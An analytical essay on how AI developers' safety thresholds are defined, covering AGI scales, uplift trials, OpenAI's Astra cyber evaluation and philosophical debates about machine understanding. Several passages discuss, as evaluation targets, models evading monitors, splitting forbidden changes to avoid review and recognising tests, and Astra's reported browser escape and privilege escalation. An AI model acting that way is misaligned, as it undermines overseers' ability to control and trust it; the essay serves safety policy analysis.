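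OpenAI has since begun to set out practices that don't depend on an ability threshold. In September 2026 it introduced a system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Neither practice requires judging the model's mental abilities, because incident reports start with something the model did and training documents start with a plan to train. But reports come after something has gone wrong, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

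### Defining general intelligence

Stealth is a narrow ability, and the argument about unforeseen uses suggests basing thresholds on a much broader one. Researchers have tried to define general intelligence precisely enough to measure it, mostly to track progress.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system has to reach its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They placed ChatGPT at "Emerging", one step below Competent. Their definition is thin in the sense used above, because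 they chose to judge capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. A system could therefore reach any level without thinking or understanding as people do.

The scale doesn't specify which tasks to include or how to weight them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it scores ten abilities, worth ten points each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies many modern intelligence tests.

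| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score would make a poor safety threshold. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which would matter little for most of the dangers in the frameworks. Equal weights also let strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia.

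Using the lowest of the ten scores would be worse than using the total. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, although GPT-5 was far better at mathematics and reasoning. The lowest score could also miss a dangerous model, since a model with no long-term memory might still explain how to make a weapon.

Separate scores for each ability are more promising. Suppose a new model, unlike its predecessors, could store new information and use it weeks later. It could learn a company's security habits, remember which tricks had failed and improve at jobs that its developer had never tested. A developer that watched for this change would have a reason to review all its threat models together, which is the best practical use of the argument about unforeseen dangers. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly divides cognition into ten abilities, including attention, metacognition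 and social cognition, and proposes comparing models with a broad sample of adults on each.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not use any of these definitions as a trigger for safeguards, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose doing so. They distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research by itself, and from "Replacement AI", which would make human labour obsolete. They also give separate names to systems that could cause a pandemic or wage cyberwar.

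The frameworks do give general ability a smaller role. Google considers a new version's performance on general benchmarks when deciding whether to repeat its full assessment, and OpenAI retests updated models whose capabilities have risen unexpectedly. A rough measure is good enough for this, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Choosing safeguards requires more specific information. A developer whose model had risen from 57 to 70 points would know that it had become more capable, but not whether to restrict the model's answers about viruses or strengthen security around its files.

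## The case for thresholds based on measured effects

A developer deciding whether to restrict a model's answers about viruses needs to know how much more harm people could do with those answers than without them. Supporters of effect-based thresholds think every threshold should be based on this comparison. In their view, only the amount of added danger matters, whether the model adds it by replacing people, making them more capable or acting alone.

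The expected harm from one kind of attack is roughly N × p × D, where N is the number of serious attempts, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and D is the damage a success would do. Suppose ten groups are trying to build a weapon, each with its own specialist and a 2% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.02, or 0.2. A new model catches mistakes in the specialists' plans, which doubles each group's chance to 4% and the expected number of successes to 0.4. Every group still needs its specialist, so the model would not cross a threshold based only on whether it can replace one.

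Now suppose a different model can replace a specialist but doesn't help groups that already have one. Five groups that could never recruit a specialist now have the same 2% chance as the others, which adds 0.1 to the original 0.2. This model crosses a replacement threshold, although it adds only half as much danger as the earlier model, which replaced no one.

Developers apply similar reasoning to the speed of AI progress, but most of their effect-based thresholds concern weapons and cyberattacks. An effect-based threshold should specify whether it measures the effect as a ratio or a difference. A model that raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million triples it, but the change is still very small. Raising the chance from 20% to 30% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds one success in every ten attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta give neither figure and use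 words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially".

### Who gets the help, and compared with what

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for known biological and chemical weapons and another that covers new ones.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | None stated | They can make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
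| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | The team can do without a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | They can create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | The expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a regulated or new one by itself |

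The choice of baseline year affects how much of a model's help counts. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023. If a new model gave people as much help as GPT-4 did, all of that help would count under a 2021 baseline, but none of it would count under a baseline of the best AI in 2023. Anthropic states no baseline for known weapons, so it is unclear whether help that an older model already offers would count.

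The result can be as ambiguous as the baseline. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Even 0.01% could matter. If ten million people had the relevant background, that would be a thousand people, although very few of them would ever try to build a weapon.

Google DeepMind has come closest to the formula above. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold was met if the model gave actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. This wording can capture a model that helps many people a little as well as one that helps a few people a lot. However, Google has to estimate the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage, and laboratory tests can inform only the estimate of success. In version 3.1 of its framework,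 Google added a lower "tracked" level for these weapons, to catch significant risks that appear before the severe ones.

### Anthropic's revision of May 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of state programmes with moderate resources. On May 26, 2026, it switched from a threshold for models that "significantly help" attackers to one for models that can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic's published explanation is a single line saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

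The new wording is much more specific. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team complete a weapons project, from design to use, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

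Anthropic's new threshold can distinguish between models. Almost any good research assistant "significantly helps" a scientist by summarising papers and analysing data, so the old wording might have applied to every leading model without showing which ones removed a real obstacle. The new wording specifies the obstacle, which Anthropic believes is scarce expertise. Evaluators could also test for this effect by giving a harmless project of similar difficulty to teams that have a specialist and teams that have only the model, then asking experts to judge the work without knowing which kind of team produced it.

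The drawback is that Anthropic no longer counts help to people who already have the expertise. The model that doubled the chances of ten groups with specialists would fall below the new threshold, even though it added twice as much danger as the model that would cross it. State programmes, which were the concern of the March 2025 threshold, might well employ their own specialists. A model could also do most of a specialist's work and stay below the threshold because the team still needed a person for one stage. If the main obstacle turned out to be practical laboratory skill, the threshold would measure the wrong thing.

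The loss is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections for known weapons whether or not a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold. If a model does cross it, protections at least as strong apply to more of the model's uses. Still, Anthropic could have kept both tests. Either replacement or a measured effect is already enough to meet its automated-research threshold, and both models in the example would have met a novel-weapons threshold defined the same way.

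### Meta's outcome-led approach

Meta has built its whole policy around effects. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known weapons to people with little skill. Meta then works out threat scenarios that could lead to it, lists the abilities a model would need to contribute to each one, and tests for those abilities. The argument for this order is that catastrophes stay much the same while the abilities of AI models keep changing.

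A model reaches Meta's High level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. It reaches the Critical level if continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Both levels describe the model before Meta adds safeguards. Meta may release a model at either level only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

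Meta's baseline has improved since the first version, which counted rival models among the existing tools. Meta now includes outcomes that attackers could not achieve with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's release no longer makes an outcome ineligible. The words "uniquely enable" could bring the problem back, because if two models are equally dangerous, neither might count as unique.

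The approach also makes clear when a model's mental abilities matter. One of Meta's outcomes is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release. A model's ability to recognise a test matters here because it could make test results a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. Meta only has to decide whether the model has enough situational awareness to make the tests unreliable, not how much would be dangerous in general.

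At the end of this chain, however, Meta still relies on ordinary capability tests. For cyberattacks, it begins with simple hacking puzzles and gives a model ten attempts at each. If the model has at least a 75% chance of solving puzzles in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves on to realistic challenges. This alert threshold is low enough that a model that solved a puzzle on only 13% of its attempts would reach it, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. To confirm the High rating, Meta might require the model to break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

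These tests will change as models improve, even if the outcomes stay the same. The approach gives developers a good reason for each test they run, but they will have no test for an attack that nobody has imagined, and Meta admits that it cannot have foreseen every scenario.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured an effect of this kind in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone on five tasks that together resembled a demanding biological procedure. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

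The AI made no significant difference to the main result. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but its largest lead, 68.8% to 55.3%, fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI having lowered the chance of success and with AI having more than doubled it.

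So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI doubled the true completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would detect the difference less than a third of the time. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would need more than 600 people. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they left the risk unchanged.

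The trial can't show how much later models help. They may give better advice, and users may have become better at asking for it. But it gives developers a reason to doubt that high scores on written tests mean a model will help with laboratory work, because the models of 2025 already did very well on written biology questions. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and newer models would show whether the gap between test scores and laboratory help is closing.

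### Testing the dangerous act itself

In cybersecurity, evaluators can often let a model carry out the dangerous act on isolated computers and copies of real software. OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how much this helps.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first, described earlier, is finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human guidance. The second is devising and carrying out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Neither condition includes a human baseline. They describe what the model can do alone, and OpenAI links that to harm through its threat model, in which a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

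On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It based that conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

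The later finding that Astra had reached the Critical level rested on more direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. On a well-defended operating system, it combined several new flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

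This evidence is much stronger than a score on a written test because it shows whether the attacks worked. But the published examples cover only a browser and an operating system, while the threshold's first condition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge that success against these targets would carry over to others, which seems reasonable given how much effort the makers of the browser and operating system put into defending them.

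The framework's rule is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The consequence was milder than this rule suggests. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, partly in response to the separate break-in at Hugging Face, and continued smaller-scale work. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

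By September 1, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. One of those safeguards monitors the model's written reasoning. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety document for the model described a substantial decline in how well that reasoning could be monitored.

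### Slow trials and moving baselines

Critics of effect-based thresholds can point out that a developer that waited for a trial of each model would usually get the results after the model was out of date. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. That same month, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and less than seven months later it declared Astra Critical.

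Supporters can reply that developers don't need a trial before every decision, because they can use occasional trials to learn how scores on faster tests relate to real effects. If novices did no better in the laboratory with a model that scored 60% on a troubleshooting test, but much better with one that scored 80%, the developer could set its alert threshold between those scores. This would take several trials, and the relationship might change as models gained new abilities, but it would be better than guessing the threshold.

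A harder problem is that researchers cannot count how many novices would go on to build a weapon, only how many complete a harmless procedure. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons and cannot definitively predict misuse.

OpenAI has responded by acting before the effect is proven. According to its safety report *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated that product, released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, describes the same practice more generally. It notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but doing well on them does not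 necessarily mean a model has reached that level.

This is a sensible way to handle severe risks. If OpenAI had waited for Hong and colleagues' results before making its decision on ChatGPT agent, it would have received an inconclusive answer about seven months later. But a threshold that applies whenever a developer can't rule out an effect is no longer based on a measured effect. The verdict depends on how good the developer's tests are, as it does at Google's stealth level. The developer can limit this problem by treating the first verdict as provisional, as OpenAI did with Astra when it tightened security on suspicion and reached a firmer conclusion 25 days later.

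A moving baseline allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. If each new model makes an attacker 25% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, four releases multiply the chance of success by about 2.4, even though no single release comes close to doubling it. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents this, but it gets harder to reproduce every year because search engines now include AI-written answers and people can't forget what they have learned from AI. Researchers can still keep a control group from using AI tools, which approximates that baseline well enough for most purposes.

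Even with a fixed baseline, other companies' models can affect what a developer has to do. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's policy is less specific. When deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are, on the grounds that one more similar model probably adds little risk. A developer could therefore weaken the safeguards that a threshold was meant to ensure, even though its model remained above that threshold.

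## Whether the verdict depends on models really understanding

Whatever kind of threshold a policy uses, a sceptic can object that the model passed the tests but doesn't really understand what it is doing. People use this objection to make at least three different claims, and whether it should affect the safeguards depends on which one the sceptic means.

Suppose a model correctly warns the operators of a chemical plant that a blocked pipe will make a tank overheat. One sceptic might make a claim about meaning, that the warning means nothing to the model because it has no experience of heat or of anything else. Another might make a claim about mechanism, that nothing inside the model represents the tank, the pipe and the flow between them, so the warning came from patterns in similar texts. A third might make a claim about carry-over and expect the model to be wrong about a plant with an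 unusual layout. Only the claim about carry-over directly gives the operators a reason to expect a mistake.

A system can succeed on new problems even if its symbols mean nothing to it, though people often assume otherwise without noticing. Nobody thinks numbers mean anything to a pocket calculator, yet it correctly does sums that nobody has typed into it before. A poor mechanism is a better reason than a lack of meaning to expect failure, though even a system with a good mechanism can make mistakes.

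### The room, the lookup table and the octopus

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument for the claim about meaning. Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a story in Chinese, some questions about it, and a rulebook in English. The rules match Chinese symbols to one another purely by shape. Searle follows them and produces answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

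The usual answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle responded by supposing that the person memorises the rulebook and works outdoors. The system is then just a part of the person, who still knows no Chinese. But a part of a person can do things the person cannot. A brain can work out where a thrown ball will land even if its owner knows none of the mathematics. The dispute is over whether the memorised program knows anything about restaurants or hamburgers, and Searle thought it obvious that it does not.

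A developer doesn't have to settle Searle's Chinese room argument, because Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about making a nerve agent, the room's answers would be as dangerous as those of someone who understood the questions.

A year later, Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* made a similar argument about mechanism. Block imagined programmers who record every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. Their machine finds a recorded conversation that matches the one so far and types the next line. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. Two systems could therefore behave identically even though only one was intelligent.

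The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is fair in an argument about what the word "intelligence" means. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the conclusion on other grounds, arguing that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

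For safety thresholds, the size problem matters more than Block's answer to it. No real model has room to store a reply to everything, so a model that keeps succeeding on varied new problems must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up answers. That method may still be crude. Block suggests that a smaller machine, with some stored conversations and a bag of tricks, might do as well as most people in a conversation test. A developer should therefore put little trust in a short test with predictable questions.

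Searle and Block both assume that their machines succeed. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, predict that a system without meaning will eventually fail. They define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their example, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and then impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can only send vague praise. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful reply because it has never learned what objects the word "stick" refers to.

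Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models answer such questions easily, but this doesn't refute the argument, which Bender and Koller limit to systems that learn only from the form of language. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from computer code paired with example inputs and correct outputs. Developers now train leading models on images and reward them for code that works, so the argument applies only partly to today's models.

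Bender and Koller also discuss translation software that learns from separate texts in two languages, with no matched translations. They write that if it became as accurate as ordinary translation software, it would follow, surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A sceptic can always respond to a model's success by saying that the task didn't require understanding. Doing so protects the claim about meaning but gives up the prediction that made the claim useful to a developer.

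*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the arguments on both sides. It cites a 2022 poll in which 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with the majority saying it could. A panel of these experts could not have applied a threshold that depended on the answer.

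Mitchell and Krakauer arrive at questions close to the three claims. They ask whether "understanding" is the wrong category for these systems, whether the systems form mental models like people's, and whether enormous numbers of statistical correlations could do the same job without such models. One of their examples shows how researchers can discover a bad mechanism. The language model BERT did nearly as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

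Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations shortcuts if they worked as well as human understanding. They suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that their survey never defines understanding or explains how to evaluate it. The 2024 paper's own framework allows different questions, answers and explanations for different purposes. This would be more useful to a developer than the survey, because the developer could at least specify which questions a model had to answer.

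### Models that can define a concept but not use it

The philosophical arguments can't show how far a particular model's success carries over, so we need experiments. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) began *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why exams work for people. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, an examiner can choose a few questions that only someone who understands the concept will answer correctly.

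In Mancoridis and colleagues' formal account, an interpretation of a concept sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if every human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. This need not hold for models. A model might agree with f* on every question in S and still be wrong elsewhere, in a way no person would be. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

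Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They were wrong about whether an example was valid a little over a quarter of the time. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1.

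In a second experiment, each model wrote new questions related to one it had already answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. Disagreement between the answer and the grade counted as a failure. The average rate was 0.62, again on the scale where guessing scores 1. A critique titled *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* removes the scaling, which lowers Llama-3.3's rate from 0.82 to 0.41. Mancoridis and colleagues explain the scale, and it is a reasonable way to show how close a model is to guessing, but a reader who takes 0.82 as the share of failures will overstate it by a factor of two.

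A more serious weakness of the study is its assumption that people who can define these concepts can also use them. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that such people supposedly wouldn't make, rather than with measured results from people. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date.

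Later work suggests the gap depends on the model and the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what other people know or believe with how well they apply that knowledge. The gap was large on one set of questions. On another it ranged from 8.5 percentage points to slightly below zero, and on a third a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at applying the knowledge than at recognising it. *PotARCin* (2026) takes the same approach to abstract puzzles, where the standard test checks only whether a model produces the right final grid.

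The Potemkin study's argument holds despite these problems. A high score on a sample of exam questions predicts a high score on more questions of the same kind, but predicting anything else from it requires what Mancoridis and colleagues call a "no potemkins" assumption. Developers make that assumption whenever they treat exam results as evidence about a threshold.

### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested a different kind of carry-over, from small problems to larger versions of the same problem. They gave models four puzzles of adjustable size and used simulators to check every move. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for n disks is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 for five disks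 and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at around seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on slightly larger puzzles. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method in advance made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

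Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment measured something else. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, so models were marked down for not solving it. Lawsen also pointed out that small error rates build up over long answers. A model that gets each word-sized piece of text right 99.99% of the time has about a 37% chance of producing 10,000 pieces without a mistake (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though in a small number of trials.

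Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles from a revised version but defended their conclusion. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at about move 40, long before a model could run out of space. Lawsen also accepts that the failures start well below the length limits, and suggests that the models stop early by choice, which could explain an unfinished answer but not an illegal move.

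A replication supports part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of around eight disks, so answer length was not the only problem. But the model reliably solved river crossings with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed and the boat held four people. The hardest crossings had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few workable sequences of moves.

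The models of early 2025 seem to have been bad at carrying out long procedures by themselves, but whether that matters for a threshold depends on what tools they can use. Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models write programs, and they cited Searle's Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools without real comprehension. Barring programs is sensible in a study of unaided reasoning, but citing Searle shifts the argument from whether performance carries over to other tasks to whether the models understand. A developer assessing a threshold has to test the model with its tools, because anyone planning an attack would let it write programs.

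Five months after the Apple study, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described methods for combining language models into a system that completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes that many steps. The paper acknowledges that a single model would almost certainly make an error over so many steps. Because a system can be reliable even when the models in it are not, developers should apply their thresholds to such systems as well as to single models.

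Results from 2026 count against the view that models succeed only where they have seen the answer. In November, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The proof-checking program Lean certified the proof, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). The system could not have copied the proof, since nobody had found one, and the proof is correct whether or not the system understood it.

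Such a proof is poor evidence of how often AI fails. When a program can recognise a correct proof, a thousand failed attempts do no harm beyond their cost. A developer that lets a model choose next year's experiments has no such program to catch the model's mistakes, so success in mathematics may not carry over to research management. A proof wouldn't undermine Searle's argument either, because he could follow rules for writing proofs without understanding them, just as he could with rules for writing Chinese.

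### Three verdicts, with the sceptic right and wrong

Anthropic's replacement test for research staff, Google's stealth level and OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons can represent the three kinds of wording. Suppose a model has done well on the tests for all three. If a sceptic's claim matters to a threshold, the verdict should depend on whether the claim is true.

None of the three verdicts depends on whether words mean anything to a model. Under Anthropic's threshold, if the experiments are equally good and cost the same, it makes no difference whether the model understood the words in the lab notes. Under Google's, the model that split a forbidden change into five small ones still found out how to avoid review and did so, whatever it experienced, if anything. OpenAI's level requires meaningful help to novices, and whether instructions help them doesn't depend on whether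 the model understands them.

Under a thick cognitive criterion, the verdict would depend on whether models really understand. Suppose Google's level applied to a model that "understands that people are watching it". If the sceptic were right about meaning, no model could reach the level, however many monitors it evaded. If the sceptic were wrong, the same model with the same logs might reach it, though it would be no more dangerous.

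The claim about mechanism doesn't affect Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, because neither specifies how a model must produce its work. It could affect Google's only through the phrase "instrumental reasoning abilities", which Google doesn't define. Someone could accept every entry in the logs and still argue that the model was matching patterns, not reasoning, and so lacked these abilities. Google presumably doesn't intend this reading, since its concern is whether the model could undermine human control. It could remove the ambiguity by deleting the phrase or defining reasoning as whatever lets a model find the steps that work.

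Evidence about how a model succeeds can still change a verdict indirectly. If researchers discovered that a model evaded the monitors only because every simulation contained the same telltale file name, Google should discount the result, as researchers discounted BERT's score. But the reason would be that the trick might not carry over to a real company.

That claim can change all three verdicts. Suppose Anthropic gives its model 200 research assignments and it does 196 of them as well as the staff would. If its success carries over to the rest of their work, the model crosses the replacement threshold. But if the sceptic is right, the model fails at the 15% of the work that the assignments didn't represent, such as noticing that a whole line of research has stopped being useful. Even one important gap like this would keep the model below the threshold, because it could not replace the entire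 staff.

The verdict is harder to reverse under Anthropic's alternative test, a doubling in the pace of progress. A model that did the other 85% of the work could easily double the pace and so meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, even if the sceptic were right about the missing 15%.

In a hypothetical trial, 30% of novices with the model complete a harmless laboratory procedure, compared with 10% of those without it. Under OpenAI's threshold, the model is High if this benefit carries over to a real weapon, but it may not be if its advice is good only on well-documented procedures. The actual trial with 153 novices shows that this worry is realistic.

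Partial failure is less reassuring here than in the case of research staff, because a threshold for harm may require only occasional success, while a threshold for replacing workers usually requires reliability. Suppose a model breaks into 80% of test systems but only 10% of real ones. The sceptic would be largely right that success in tests doesn't carry over to real systems, but an attacker who can easily try 20 real targets would still expect two successes.

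Under Google's "cannot rule out" standard, the carry-over claim matters more for clearing a model than for placing it at the stealth level. A model that evades the monitors in most simulations reaches the level unless Google has good evidence that it would fail in a real company, so doubts about the tests are not enough to clear it. A model that does badly stays below the level if its failures carry over, because Google can then rule out the danger. If they don't, the test results don't show that the model is safe, and Google may have to treat it as having reached the level.

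If models misunderstand things in unfamiliar ways, they may also have abilities where a tester used to people would not look for them. Sceptics seldom mention this possibility, but it follows from their own evidence. When a person fails an easy task, there is good reason to expect them to fail a harder one. But in the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and only about four in a river crossing that can be solved in 11. Someone who had seen only the river crossing would have badly underestimated how well the model could do at Tower of Hanoi.

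| Threshold | If the model lacks meaning or consciousness | If it has no inner model of the subject | If test results don't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacing all research staff | No change | No change | A model that passed may not cross |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | No change | No change, unless "reasoning" refers to a particular process | A model that failed may still reach the level |
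| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | No change | No change | A model that passed may not be High |
| Invented thick criterion: "understands that people are watching it" | Not met, whatever the model does | Probably not met | Can change either way |

Careful wording can prevent the other two disputes, but not the one in the last column. A developer can never test a model on every task it will face, so every verdict depends on a judgment about how well the tested tasks represent real use. Even a measured doubling in research speed, which involves no artificial test, describes past work and may not predict the next project.

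### Whether "understanding" is shorthand for carry-over

Someone could object that these claims should never have been separated. A teacher who decides that a pupil understands fractions expects the pupil to cope with fractions that were not in the exercise book. On this view, "understanding" is our ordinary word for success that carries over to exercises nobody has written, so no list of exercises can replace it. Removing the word from a threshold would leave a developer with only a checklist.

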